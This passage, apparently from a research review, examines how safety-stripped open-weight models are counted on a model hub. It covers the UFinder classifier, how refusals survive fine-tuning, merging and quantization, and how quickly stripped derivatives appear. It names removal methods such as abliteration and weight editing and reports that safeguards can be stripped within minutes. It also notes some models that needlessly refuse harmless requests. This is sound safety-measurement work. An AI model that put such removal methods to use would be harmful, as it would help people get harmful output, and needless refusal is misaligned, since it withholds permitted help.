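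Lin and colleagues drew a graph linking each of the 17,104 models and 1,309 associated datasets to whatever people made from it. They then used an embedding model, which turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers, to convert each node's card, named parents and named datasets into a list of 4,096 numbers. A further marker records whether the node is a model or a dataset.

UFinder is a graph attention network. It rewrites each node's list using the lists of its neighbours, and learns during training how much weight to give each neighbour. For a node *v* and a neighbour *u*, it first computes a raw score:

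e(v,u) = **a** · LeakyReLU(**W**[h(v) ‖ h(u)])

Here h(v) and h(u) are the two nodes' lists, and ‖ joins them end to end. **W** and **a** are weights learned in training. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones, which lets the network learn more than simple sums. The next step turns the raw scores into attention weights that add up to 1 across all of the node's neighbours *k*:

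α(v,u) = exp(e(v,u)) / Σₖ exp(e(v,k))

The node's new list is the weighted sum of its neighbours' lists:

h′(v) = Σᵤ α(v,u) **W** h(u)

Larch-Mix is a merge of Larch-Clinic and Larch-Unbound. Graph attention networks usually count a node as one of its own neighbours, so Larch-Mix has three. If the raw scores are 2 for Larch-Unbound, 1 for Larch-Mix itself and 0 for Larch-Clinic, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Larch-Unbound, the safety-stripped parent, then receives two thirds of the weight, even if Larch-Mix's model card never mentions refusals.

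A small final network converts the new list into probabilities for "uncensored" and "censored", and UFinder assigns the more probable label. A separate final network classifies datasets as ordinary, toxic, or "de-aligned" (cleared of refusals).

### Scores against simpler methods

Lin and colleagues trained and tested UFinder on models with known labels. The stripped group consisted of the 352 models from the directory and a random 866 of those tagged "uncensored". For the ordinary group, two security professionals read the cards of models from companies and non-profit organisations, and kept 1,218 whose cards both agreed described safety training. The researchers then split the labelled examples into five equal parts and tested UFinder on each part after training it on the other four.

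| Method | Accuracy on models | Accuracy on datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 74.18% | 69.01% |
| Language model reading the metadata | 85.43% | 70.76% |
| Label propagation (a simpler graph method) | 86.95% | 61.15% |
| UFinder without the other kind of node | 98.32% | 88.86% |
| UFinder | 98.85% | 91.35% |

Keyword matching did worse than one might expect, given that most of the stripped examples contained the word it looks for. Lin and colleagues report a precision of 82.60% and a recall of 74.18%, both apparently averaged over the stripped and ordinary groups. If so, it must have labelled nearly all of one group correctly but only about half of the other. It probably did worse on the ordinary group, because companies' model cards often discuss the kinds of content that their safety training covers.

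UFinder's lead of 13 percentage points was over Llama 3.3 70B, which may be a weak baseline. When Sokhansanj had five language models judge whether 300 responses complied with a request, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the human labels 68.3% of the time and GPT-5 99.7%. Judging a response is a different task from judging a model card, but UFinder's lead over a stronger language model could well be much smaller.

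It is also unclear how much of the score comes from lineage. Removing the datasets lowered UFinder's score on models by only half a percentage point, and GraphSAGE, a simpler network without attention, scored 98.81%. Lin and colleagues did not report results for a version that reads the text of the cards but ignores the links, so we don't know whether the text alone would score nearly as well.

The labelled examples were probably easier to classify than the models UFinder was built to find. The makers of most of the stripped examples openly said they had removed the safeguards, and the ordinary examples had model cards that described their safety training. The annotators also dropped every candidate they disagreed about, which removed the hard cases from the test.

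### Where UFinder goes wrong

Many of the false alarms came from model cards that warn of unpredictable or harmful output. Such a card reads somewhat like that of a stripped model, even if its maker added the warning out of caution. Lin and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which they say has had safety training. But Llama-3.2-1B is the version without chat training. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) found that its larger counterpart, Llama-3.2-3B, complied with 88% of harmful requests. UFinder may have been right to flag Llama-3.2-1B under Lin and colleagues' own definition, in which case the label was wrong.

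UFinder can miss uncensored models and datasets when most of their neighbours are ordinary. It misclassified one dataset that was linked mostly to ordinary datasets, even though its maker described it as uncensored. It could also miss a stripped model whose only neighbour is a well-known parent that refuses harmful requests. Missing information causes both false positives and false negatives, since the network has almost no evidence for classifying a node with neither a description nor links. UFinder may well do worst on distant derivatives because their model cards are short.

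Lin and colleagues also tested how models respond to harmful questions. They randomly picked 12 uncensored models made by each of four methods (training, abliteration, merging and compression) and added the parents of those 48 models, for a total of 106. UFinder had labelled 84 of them uncensored and 22 ordinary. They asked each model 55 harmful questions, five from each of 11 categories, and used a program to search the answers for 227 known refusal phrases. The models labelled uncensored answered 69.29% of the questions without any of these phrases, compared with 23.12% for those labelled ordinary.

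The researchers concluded that all 84 were uncensored. The gap between the group averages is convincing, but they did not state what compliance rate an individual model had to reach to count as uncensored. The sample is also small, so even if all 48 randomly chosen models deserved their label, up to about 6% of the full list, or some 700 models, could still be mislabeled. The 22 ordinary models were parents of the others, so they can't be used to estimate how many stripped models are among the 5,506 candidates that UFinder rejected.

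### When stripped models are rare

Half of the models in the test were stripped, so an accuracy of 98.85% meant that nearly every flagged model was stripped. Stripped models are rare on the hub as a whole, so with the same error rates, a much larger share of the models flagged there would be false positives.

Suppose that 1% of 100,000 models are stripped, and that UFinder gets 1.15% of each group wrong.

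| | Stripped | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 989 | 1,139 | 2,128 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 97,861 | 97,872 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

UFinder would find almost all of the stripped models, but only 989 of the 2,128 models it flagged, about 46%, would be stripped. The other 1,139 would be false alarms, because the ordinary group is 99 times as large and even a small error rate on it produces many. Stripped models may also make up less than 1% of the hub. Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories were about 0.4% of the 2 million models then on the hub, and at that rate only about a quarter of the flagged models would be stripped.

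Lin and colleagues avoided most of this problem by running UFinder only on their 17,104 candidates, most of which came from a search for suspicious terms. UFinder flagged 11,598 of them (68%). If its error rates were the same as in the test, only about 60 of the flagged models would be false alarms. The candidates were probably harder to judge than the test cases, but even if UFinder wrongly flagged 10% of the ordinary candidates, there would be about 600 false alarms, or 5% of the flagged models.

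Because of this filter, UFinder cannot identify a stripped model outside the candidate pool. Larch-Unbound would enter the pool only if it matched one of the 15 terms, turned up under a mainstream name, or appeared in the directory or the applications. The search by mainstream names returned an average of 38 models per name, far fewer than the most popular families contain. UFinder is promising because it can find stripped models that their makers don't advertise as stripped, but most models in the candidate pool are advertised that way.

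### How definitions drive the totals

The three totals also differ because the teams defined "uncensored" differently. 10a Labs counted only models whose safeguards someone had intentionally removed. Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had any.

The effect is greatest on downloads. The most popular model on Lin and colleagues' list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model from Mistral AI. The top ten also includes two models that the company trained to follow instructions and four older models from the GPT-Neo and GPT-J series. None of these seven models had its safeguards removed. Together they have 72.6 million downloads, about 40% of the total for all 11,598 models. Without them, the average falls from 15,461 downloads per model to about 9,200. The seven also have more downloads than the 43.1 million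 that Sokhansanj recorded for the entire keyword list.

The broad definition makes sense for Lin and colleagues' study of cybercrime, because a criminal has no reason to care whether a model lost its refusals or never had them. GPT-J, which was released without refusal training, reportedly powered at least one malicious chatbot sold on underground forums. But a measure of how fast people are removing safeguards has to exclude models that were released without refusal training.

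Behavioural tests can't distinguish models whose safeguards were removed from models that comply with harmful requests for other reasons. Messenger put 20 harmful requests to each of 14 models. The five whose safeguards had been deliberately removed complied with 82% to 100% of them. Two base models without chat training complied with 75% and 88%. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an official release, complied with 95%, and the other six instruction models with 5% to 57%. A cut-off of 70% compliance would flag all five stripped models, but also three that nobody had stripped.

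Adult content can also be mistaken for a sign of removed safeguards. Sokhansanj's search terms include "roleplay", which makers use for everything from fantasy games to erotica. A model trained to play a character may still refuse to help with fraud or weapons. On Lin and colleagues' list, 3,446 models, or 30%, advertise adult role-play. Some makers of such models have surely removed the refusals too, but the word alone doesn't show that. Anyone can check how far Sokhansanj's total falls without "roleplay", because the script recorded the term behind each match and the data are public.

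### A labelling protocol

A better census would start with a written definition, fixed before the search. A suitable definition of a safety-stripped model is "a derivative whose maker deliberately weakened or removed its trained refusals, or a copy of such a derivative". The definition should also settle borderline cases, such as a merge with one stripped parent or a model whose maker advertises a removal that did not work.

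The search for candidates should use lineage as well as names, because parent tags bring in models with uninformative names. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which proposes a safety patch for fine-tuned models, starts its census with the declared fine-tunes and adapters of chosen base models. It then keeps those whose cards match terms about training or safety, and passes the cards to a judge. A census of stripped models could add keyword matches and all models from known producers, which would catch some models without a parent tag.

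Each candidate then needs to be checked against several signals, because no single signal is reliable in every case. Names and cards show what the maker intended, parent models and datasets help when the card gives little detail, and a behavioural test shows whether the removal worked. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tested public abliterated models and found that 14 of the 71 with complete results still refused harmful requests. The 71 were not a random sample, but the result shows that a maker's claim is not enough to establish that a model's safeguards are gone.

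A model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads a request, offer further evidence. In a model with refusal training, they usually differ clearly between harmful and harmless requests. Messenger classified the 14 models by the size of this difference and matched their category labels in 10 cases. The test isn't sufficient on its own, because one stripped fine-tune complied with 97% of the harmful requests even though its activations looked normal.

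Hurtado compared each model with its parent using both activations and weights. The score combines how much of the parent's activation difference survives with how far the change in the weights follows a single simple pattern, as it often does after abliteration. Across 57 stripped models and 37 ordinary derivatives, a randomly chosen stripped model scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one 95% of the time. On model families not used to set the threshold, the method caught 90% of the stripped models and wrongly flagged 11% of the ordinary ones.

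At those rates, the comparison is useful for checking a shortlist but would produce too many false positives across the whole hub. If 1% of the hub's models were stripped, only about 8% of the flagged models would be. The comparison also requires the correct parent model, so a team should check the lineage link before trusting the score.

Next, two reviewers should label a random sample of models by hand, without seeing the automatic labels. The team should keep the cases they disagree about, since leaving them out makes any classifier look more accurate. If about 90% of the flagged models deserve their label, a sample of 400 of them would measure that share to within 3 percentage points. The team can then use the share to correct its total instead of reporting the raw count.

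The number of missed models is harder to estimate. If 2 million unflagged models include 4,000 stripped ones, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two stripped models, too few for a useful estimate. The team can sample more efficiently by drawing separate samples from groups where missed models are likely, such as the unflagged children of stripped models and the unflagged uploads of known producers, plus one from the remaining unflagged models. It then weights each result by the size of its group.

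Finally, three separate labels should replace the single yes-or-no label. "Deliberate removal" requires evidence of what the maker did or intended, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. "Never-trained refusal" covers base models and instruction models released without effective safety training. "Adult content" describes a model's purpose and can apply alone or with either of the other labels. The hub's "Not-For-All-Audiences" marker is a starting point for this label but provides little information about refusals. On Lin and colleagues' list, 1,916 models carry the marker.

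In the Larch family, Larch and Larch-Clinic would get none of the three labels. Larch-Unbound would get "deliberate removal", and its quantized copy would inherit the label with a note that it is a copy. Larch-Mix and Larch-Mix-Q4 would both remain undecided until somebody tested Larch-Mix. If the team publishes the evidence behind each label, a researcher who prefers a broader or narrower definition can recount the list without repeating the search.

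## Testing whether refusals survive fine-tuning, merging and quantization

Researchers can test whether refusals survive each link in a lineage graph by giving the parent and its derivative the same harmful requests, grading the answers in the same way, and comparing the two compliance rates. If the rates match, the derivative has inherited its parent's refusals, or the lack of them. If the derivative complies far more often, it has lost refusals.

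The plain difference between the rates can mislead, because a parent that already answers most requests has few refusals left to lose. It helps to work out what share of the parent's refusals disappeared:

share lost = (derivative's rate − parent's rate) / (100% − parent's rate)

Suppose Larch complies with 20% of harmful requests and its safety-stripped fine-tune, Larch-Unbound, complies with 80%. Out of every 100 harmful requests, Larch refuses 80 and Larch-Unbound refuses 20, so Larch-Unbound has lost 60 of the 80 refusals, or 75%.

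### Deliberate removal

Lin and colleagues made this comparison with the 48 derivatives they had sampled to check their classifier, 12 for each of four methods. Each rate is again the share of the 55 harmful questions that a model answered without a known refusal phrase. The last column below is calculated from their averages.

| Method | Parents' compliance | Derivatives' compliance | Share of refusals lost |
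|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on uncensored data | 20.61% | 77.58% | 72% |
| Direct weight editing | 12.51% | 68.03% | 63% |
| Merging | 62.46% | 65.82% | 9% |
| Compression | 71.90% | 68.11% | None |

A search for refusal phrases counts gibberish as compliance, so Lin and colleagues also had two language models score how harmful each answer was, from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's average score rose from 1.71 to 4.43 with retraining and from 1.52 to 4.32 with direct editing. The derivatives were therefore giving harmful answers, not just omitting refusal phrases.

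With only 55 questions, a single model's rate is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, and the difference between the averages of two groups of 12 models is uncertain by about 5. Chance could easily explain the changes of 3 or 4 points after merging and compression, but the jumps of more than 55 points after retraining and direct editing are far too large for that.

Lin and colleagues had to use derivatives already on the hub. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, altered official models themselves and tested each one before and after, so the alteration must explain any change. They used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons, and the altered ones with up to 95%. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which complied much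 more often than the other original Llama models even before it was altered.

The best-known figures come from Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which tested 20 stripped models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the stripped models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%, but most of the stripped models' parents were not among the five unmodified models. One of those five, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, also raised the unmodified average by complying with 39% of the requests. The other four averaged about 14%.

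The September 2025 preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports results for each model, and a few of these can be paired to compare a parent with its stripped version. Qwen2.5 32B complied with 12% of requests, and a directly edited version complied with 82%. For Qwen2.5 14B, the rate rose from 4% to 67%. For the DeepSeek model, it rose from 41% to 59% in an "uncensored" version. The DeepSeek model was the most compliant of the three parents, but its stripped version was the least compliant of the three, so a parent's compliance rate is a poor guide to how a stripped version will behave.

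### Why the preprint and the journal version differ

In the preprint, the two group averages are 74.1% and 18.8%, and readers may still see 74.1% quoted instead of the journal's 80.0%. The most likely reason for the difference is a change of grader. In the preprint, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model graded the responses, and Sokhansanj checked its grades only by inspection.

For the journal version, Sokhansanj switched to GPT-5 as the grader, which agreed with hand labels on 99.7% of 300 randomly chosen responses, compared with 89.0% for the DeepSeek model. A grader that mislabels 11% of responses, mostly in the same direction, can easily shift an average by 6 points.

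The journal figure is the better one to cite, but the 99.7% from the check behind it measures agreement with only one person. Sokhansanj wrote the final prompts, adopted the grading rules and supplied every human label. In January 2026 the journal published a two-page notice on *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which anyone citing the article should also consult.

Rates from different studies are hard to compare even when the grading is sound, because they depend heavily on the questions. The models that Lin and colleagues labelled uncensored answered 89% of the questions about malware but only 40% of those about adult content. Sokhansanj found the smallest increase for prompts that invited biased answers. A 10-point gap between two studies may be due entirely to their different questions, so a transmission test has to put the same questions to parent and child.

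### Accidental loss in ordinary fine-tunes

People can also weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data could make it more willing to answer harmful requests. A developer who fine-tunes a model for medicine or coding might therefore unknowingly publish a model that is less safe than its parent.

This is plausible because ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model only for matching the new examples. If those examples contain no harmful requests, nothing in the training protects the model's refusals. *Safety Direction Adapter* reports in its literature survey that refusal training may mostly affect the first few words of a reply. If so, fine-tuning a model to open every answer helpfully could undo much of that training.

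The most direct evidence from the hub comes from the same study. It compared 20 public models related to four official chat models with their official relatives on 15 benchmarks. Each benchmark is scored from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The table shows the average number of points the derivatives lost, so a negative number means they scored higher than the official model.

| Official chat model | Derivatives | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
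|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 4.9 | 4.8 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4 | −0.7 | 2.3 | 20.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | −1.4 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4 | 2.3 | −0.1 | 3.5 | 8.5 |

The 20 models' scores on harmful requests fell by only about 2 points on average, compared with more than 55 points for deliberate safety removal in Lin and colleagues' test. The 20 models lost far more general ability than safety. In two of the four families, the average derivative was slightly safer than the official model.

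Individual models varied widely around these averages. One coding fine-tune of Qwen3 1.7B lost 13.5 points on harmful requests. Another fine-tune of the same parent, trained to call software functions, gained 18.5 points but lost almost 30 points on harmless requests because it wrongly refused so many of them. Neither the task listed on a model's card nor the presence of a safety note reliably predicted the change.

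The 4.9-point average for Llama 3.2 1B overstates accidental loss. The eight models include one abliterated model and the version that Meta released without chat training, which isn't a derivative of the chat model. Without these two, the average loss is 3.3 points. Most of that comes from one fine-tune that lost 14.2 points, and the other five lost 1.1 points on average.

Strangely, the abliterated model lost only 1.9 points, less than an ordinary function-calling fine-tune. The edit may have failed, as Hurtado found some do. The scoring may also be too coarse to detect the change. Even the unaltered official Llama model scored only 55.8 on harmful requests, so the graders judged it unsafe on about 44% of them.

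The three language models that voted on each answer all agreed on only 22.4% of almost 276,000 answers, which is good reason to doubt their grades. In a test of a repair for weakened refusals, using one grader instead of the majority vote could turn an apparent gain in safety into a loss. The researchers also chose models with informative model cards and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their averages don't estimate the typical loss of safety across the hub. The study supports the claim that ordinary fine-tuning strengthens or weakens refusals unpredictably, but it is weak evidence for the size of the average change.

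The researchers also measured how closely each derivative's internal signal for refusal matched that of the official model. The match was only weakly related to the derivative's overall loss across the four measures, and some models kept the signal almost intact but still did much worse. This check is less demanding than the behavioural test, but it did not replace it.

A census of stripped models therefore needs a separate label for ordinary fine-tunes that lost their refusals unintentionally.

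### What merges and quantized copies inherit

Larch-Mix, the invented merge of an ordinary and a safety-stripped parent, still has no label. The obvious guess is that its compliance rate lies between those of its parents. Lin and colleagues describe a real merge that fits this guess. The stripped parent answered 47 of the 55 questions, the other parent answered 26, and the merge answered 32, which is closer to the other parent's count. By GPT-4o's harmfulness scores, however, the merge was almost level with its more harmful parent, at 4.65 against 4.69.

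Other merges fit the guess less clearly. The most compliant model in the preprint *Uncensored AI in the Wild* was a merge that answered 96% of requests, while one of its parents answered 88%. The published results don't cover its other parents, so the merge's rate may still lie within the range of its parents' rates. But nobody can work out a merge's rate from one parent alone, so a researcher would have to test Larch-Mix before labelling it.

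Across the 12 merges that Lin and colleagues tested, average compliance with harmful requests was 62.46% before merging and 65.82% after. The parents' high average shows that many of them had already lost their refusals. The merges also came from a list of models that the classifier had labelled uncensored, so merges that had regained their refusals were less likely to be included. The result shows that compliance often survives merging, but it provides little evidence about what happens when someone merges two models that both refuse harmful requests.

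The same limit applies to quantization. In Lin and colleagues' test, the parent models already complied with 71.90% of requests, and their quantized copies complied with 68.11%. Quantizing a stripped model therefore leaves it stripped, as expected, since quantization only rounds the weights. This matters because 8,644 of the 11,598 models on their list are quantized copies. Sokhansanj's results agree, since the second most compliant of the 20 stripped models was a copy stored at 5 bits per weight.

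A sample of stripped models can't show whether quantization weakens intact refusals. Rounding is a small change with no particular target, so most refusals should survive. But *Safety Direction Adapter* cites earlier work in which safety training proved brittle under pruning, which compresses a model by deleting some of its weights. To test quantization properly, researchers would need to take models that refuse reliably, quantize each at several levels of precision, and ask every version the same questions. They would need far more than 55 questions, because a loss of 3 points would be undetectable with so few.

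### Whether refusals can return

If stripped models' descendants regained their refusals, a stripped ancestor would predict behavior less well with each generation. One result suggests that merging could cause this. The merge that answered 32 of the 55 questions refused the other 23, while its more compliant parent had refused only eight, so mixing in a more cautious model brought some refusals back.

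Later fine-tuning could have a similar effect. Ordinary chat datasets often contain refusals, so some makers of stripped models filter them out first. A hobbyist who fine-tuned Larch-Unbound on an unfiltered dataset might teach it to refuse some requests again. The function-calling fine-tune that became 18.5 points safer shows that refusals can increase without anyone intending it, although its parent was not a stripped model. A lineage graph lists the ordinary fine-tunes of each stripped model, so researchers could easily test this directly by comparing those children with their parents, and the grandchildren with both.

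Deliberate repair can also restore some of the lost safety. *Safety Direction Adapter* proposes an adapter that is computed once from an official chat model and then attached to its derivatives. It raised the average score on harmful requests for the eight Llama 3.2 1B models from 50.9 to 59.3, above the official model's 55.8. The other three families gained between 1.3 and 5.6 points. In the two families of larger models, the adapter tended to help uncensored derivatives less than others.

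Repairs may work less well on models from the hub than in the laboratory. An earlier method, SafetyLock, reportedly cut harmful responses from about 60% to under 1% in models that its developers had fine-tuned. When *Safety Direction Adapter* tested SafetyLock on the same eight Llama models, the score on harmful requests rose by only 5.8 points, and the score on harmless ones fell by 13.8. Moreover, a person who downloads a stripped model for its compliance has no reason to install a repair.

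### What a compliance rate leaves out

A compliance rate counts vague answers along with detailed ones. In the preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the 20 stripped models complied with 74% of requests on average but gave complete answers to only about 64%. One model complied with 90% and answered 73% in full.

The rate also doesn't measure damage to the model's other abilities. Sokhansanj found that 2.6% of the stripped models' responses were nonsense and another 0.6% were errors, while the unmodified models produced neither. These low rates are somewhat reassuring, but all 50 requests were unsafe, so the test could not show whether the models had become worse at ordinary work.

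Dombrowski and colleagues measured answer quality by having a language model grade answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Retraining lowered quality by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while direct weight editing hardly changed it. Models retrained on harmless examples also lost quality, so much of the damage probably comes from hasty retraining rather than the loss of refusals. These models' scores on multiple-choice questions barely changed, so testing them only with such questions would have missed the damage.

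On those multiple-choice questions, which covered knowledge related to biological weapons, the smallest Llama model answered about 55% correctly and the largest about 85%. Removing their refusals made little difference to either score. A small stripped model may answer every harmful request and still get much of the substance wrong, because it never had the knowledge. Refusal tests don't measure this knowledge, so the small model's compliance rate would look just as alarming as that of a far more capable model.

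Finally, a test of only harmful requests can't distinguish a careful model from one that refuses almost everything. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of the harmless requests in one benchmark and still complied with 12% of the harmful ones. The study's two graders agreed closely about needless refusals but differed substantially about harmful compliance, which is what a transmission test measures. A good test would therefore include harmless requests, use more than one grader, and report how often the graders disagreed.

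The table sets out what each kind of link appears to pass on.

| Link from parent to derivative | What the derivative inherits | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on uncensored data | The parent's knowledge, but few of its refusals and sometimes poorer answers | Strong: large changes in hub models and in controlled tests |
| Direct weight editing | The parent's knowledge and most of its answer quality, but few of its refusals | Strong for successful edits, though some edits fail |
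| Ordinary fine-tuning | Most refusals on average, with large gains and losses in individual models | Moderate that refusals change, weak on the typical amount |
| Merging with a stripped parent | Often much of that parent's compliance, sometimes diluted | Weak: 12 merges and a few individual cases |
| Merging two parents that both refuse | Probably most refusals | Very weak: Lin and colleagues tested merges labelled uncensored |
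| Quantizing a stripped model | Nearly all of its compliance | Moderate: 12 compressed models, with a plausible mechanism |
| Quantizing a model that refuses | Probably most refusals | Very weak: inferred from how rounding works |
| Adding a safety patch | The derivative's abilities, with some refusals restored and sometimes more needless ones | Moderate for small models, weak for larger and stripped ones |

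## Measuring how quickly safety-stripped derivatives appear

The speed at which safety-stripped models appear can mean three things. The lag is the time from a base model's release to its first stripped derivative. The monthly rate is the number of new stripped models on the hub each month, and the share is the proportion of all new derivatives that are stripped. In the invented Larch family, the first stripped derivative was Larch-Unbound, published on day 25, so the lag is 25 days. The family gained three derivatives in its first 30 days, two of them stripped (Larch-Unbound and its quantized copy). A team that leaves out quantized copies would count one stripped model out of two derivatives.

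These measures can change independently. Suppose the hub gains 10,000 derivatives in one month, 100 of them stripped, and 30,000 in the same month a year later, 300 of them stripped. The monthly rate has tripled, but the share is still 1%. The lag might also have fallen from a week to an hour because the same producers now work faster. A developer needs the lag to estimate how long a model's refusals will last after release. The share shows whether safety-stripping is growing faster than the hub.

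### Estimating the lag

The lag between a base model's release and its first stripped derivative is easy to measure once that derivative exists. If a base model came out five days before the crawl and nobody has stripped it yet, its lag is unknown but longer than five days. Statisticians call such an observation "censored", in a sense unrelated to refusals. Leaving these models out makes lags look too short, because models that take longer to be stripped are more likely to have no stripped derivative yet.

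The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, counts each unfinished case for as long as somebody observed it. It estimates S(t), the share of base models that still have no stripped derivative after *t* days:

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), multiplied over every day *i* up to *t* on which a first stripped derivative appeared

Here dᵢ is the number of base models that got their first stripped derivative on that day, and nᵢ is the number still under observation without one just before that day. In an example with five base models, three got their first stripped derivative on days 1, 3 and 10. The other two had none when their observation ended on days 5 and 30.

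| Day | What happens | Models still waiting | Share without a stripped derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stripped derivative appears | 5 | 1 × 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 3 | A stripped derivative appears | 4 | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
| 5 | Observation of one model ends | 3 | 0.60 |
| 10 | A stripped derivative appears | 2 | 0.60 × 1/2 = 0.30 |
| 30 | Observation of the last model ends | 1 | 0.30 |

The median lag is 10 days, because day 10 is the first day on which the share falls to half or below. The mean of the three observed lags is only 4.7 days. Treating the two unfinished waits as if they ended on their last observed day gives a mean of 9.8 days, which is also too low because both waits were longer. Calculating the true mean would require guessing how long the last model's wait would have lasted, but the median does not depend on that guess.

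An estimate from five models is fragile. If a stripped derivative of the model last observed on day 5 had appeared on day 6, the median would be 6 days instead of 10. A real study would need dozens of base models and should report the whole curve with its margins of error.

The method also assumes that the unfinished cases would behave like the others. This assumption fails if producers now work much faster than they used to, because the newest base models have also been observed for the shortest time. Separate curves for each half-year would reduce the problem.

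Researchers have to list the base models before they search for stripped ones. If they start from stripped models and look up the parents, they will miss every base model that nobody stripped. The lag they can find between a base model's release and its stripped derivative is also limited to 30 days for a model released 30 days before the crawl, but to two years for one released two years before, so lags would seem to shrink over time even if nothing had changed.

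### The dated cases so far

No published study seems to have estimated the lag between a base model's release and the appearance of safety-stripped derivatives across a defined set of models. The available evidence consists of individual dated cases, mostly from news reports and companies.

One of the fullest timelines concerns Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to EnGenious' *Qwen 3.8 Launched Friday. By Monday, It Had No Guardrails Left* (2026), Alibaba released the weights on the afternoon of 14 August 2026. An independent uploader published a stripped version on 15 August, and a quantized version followed on 16 August. By 17 August the first stripped version had 4,285 downloads. EnGenious sells audits of AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in safeguards being fragile. It also gives no data for its claim that a stripped version usually appears within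 a week. The dates should be easy to check against the hub.

*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times, gives a shorter lag. The creator of an automated removal tool told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He is probably about as fast as anyone could be, and his figure is for removing the safeguards, not for publishing the result. In the newspaper's own test, removing the safeguards from an older Meta model took less than 10 minutes. If the work takes minutes, most of the lag must be the wait for somebody with suitable hardware to take an interest.

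These cases probably make the typical lag look shorter than it is, because they involve prominent models and because news stories don't cover models that no one has stripped. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) examined ten base models. Nine already had public stripped derivatives, but a search found none for the tenth. A lag study would have to include that model and record that no derivative had been found yet.

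### When the clock starts

A company may announce a model, offer it through its own service and publish its weights on three different dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight releases, recommends recording these dates separately. The lag before a safety-stripped derivative appears should be measured from the date the weights become available, because outsiders can't edit them before then. The weights became available 11 days after the announcement for Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, and 264 days after for the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Measuring from the announcement would add those days to the lag.

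Even a model's release date can be hard to establish, as GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai shows. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 28 August as the date the weights reached the hub, while noze's *GLM-5.3* gives 25 August. The dates possibly differ because a company can create a repository privately and open it to the public later, which would make the hub's creation date earlier than the public release.

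A three-day difference matters little for a lag of several months, but it could double a lag of three days. Gizmodo's *While AI industry frets over safeguards, one company is building a model that doesn't say no* reported that by early September a start-up was selling access to a stripped version of GLM-5.3. The product is a paid service, so it might never appear in a lineage graph. A study of the hub alone would find a longer lag for GLM-5.3 if the first stripped version appeared there later.

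The end of the lag also needs a definition. Some models that their makers call abliterated still refuse harmful requests, so a team should test the first candidate before recording the lag as over. If that candidate still refuses, the lag continues until a later one complies.

### New stripped models per month

Monthly rates have better evidence than lags, but the available figures cover different periods and count different things.

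| Source | Period | What it counts | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | April 2023 to March 2025 | New models that their classifier labelled uncensored, including quantized copies | 42 in the first month, 872 in the last |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to October 2025 | New original stripped models | About 89 a month |
| 10a Labs | November 2025 to early March 2026 | New original stripped models | About 338 a month |
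| NPR | 2024 to May 2026 | All abliterated models listed on the hub | About 600, then over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | All models on the hub with any of three tags for removed safeguards | More than 6,500 |

The increase that Lin and colleagues found can be expressed as a doubling time, the number of months that the monthly rate would take to double if it grew steadily:

doubling time = months elapsed × ln 2 / ln(last rate / first rate)

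An increase from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025 is a 20.8-fold rise in 23 months. The doubling time is therefore 23 × 0.693 / 3.03, or about 5.3 months, which is equivalent to growth of 14% a month.

The calculation uses only the counts from the first and last months, and the first count is small. If the classifier had found 84 models in April 2023 instead of 42, the doubling time would be 6.8 months. A line fitted to all 24 months would be less sensitive to one unusual month.

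Quantized copies could affect the doubling time even more. They make up about three quarters of Lin and colleagues' full list. If that share also held for the 872 models from March 2025, only about 218 of them were not copies. In the extreme case where none of the 42 models from April 2023 were copies, the doubling time for non-copies would be 9.7 months. The true doubling time for newly made models is therefore probably between 5 and 10 months.

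The growth did not continue at that pace. Doubling every 5.3 months from March 2025 would have produced about 3,300 new models in January 2026. 10a Labs found that uploads peaked at between 879 and 1,077 models a month in early 2026, a count that apparently includes copies. The two teams used different definitions, but that can hardly explain a threefold gap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* also reports that growth was fastest in late 2024 and slowed in the months before August 2025, which it attributes to companies releasing fewer notable base models.

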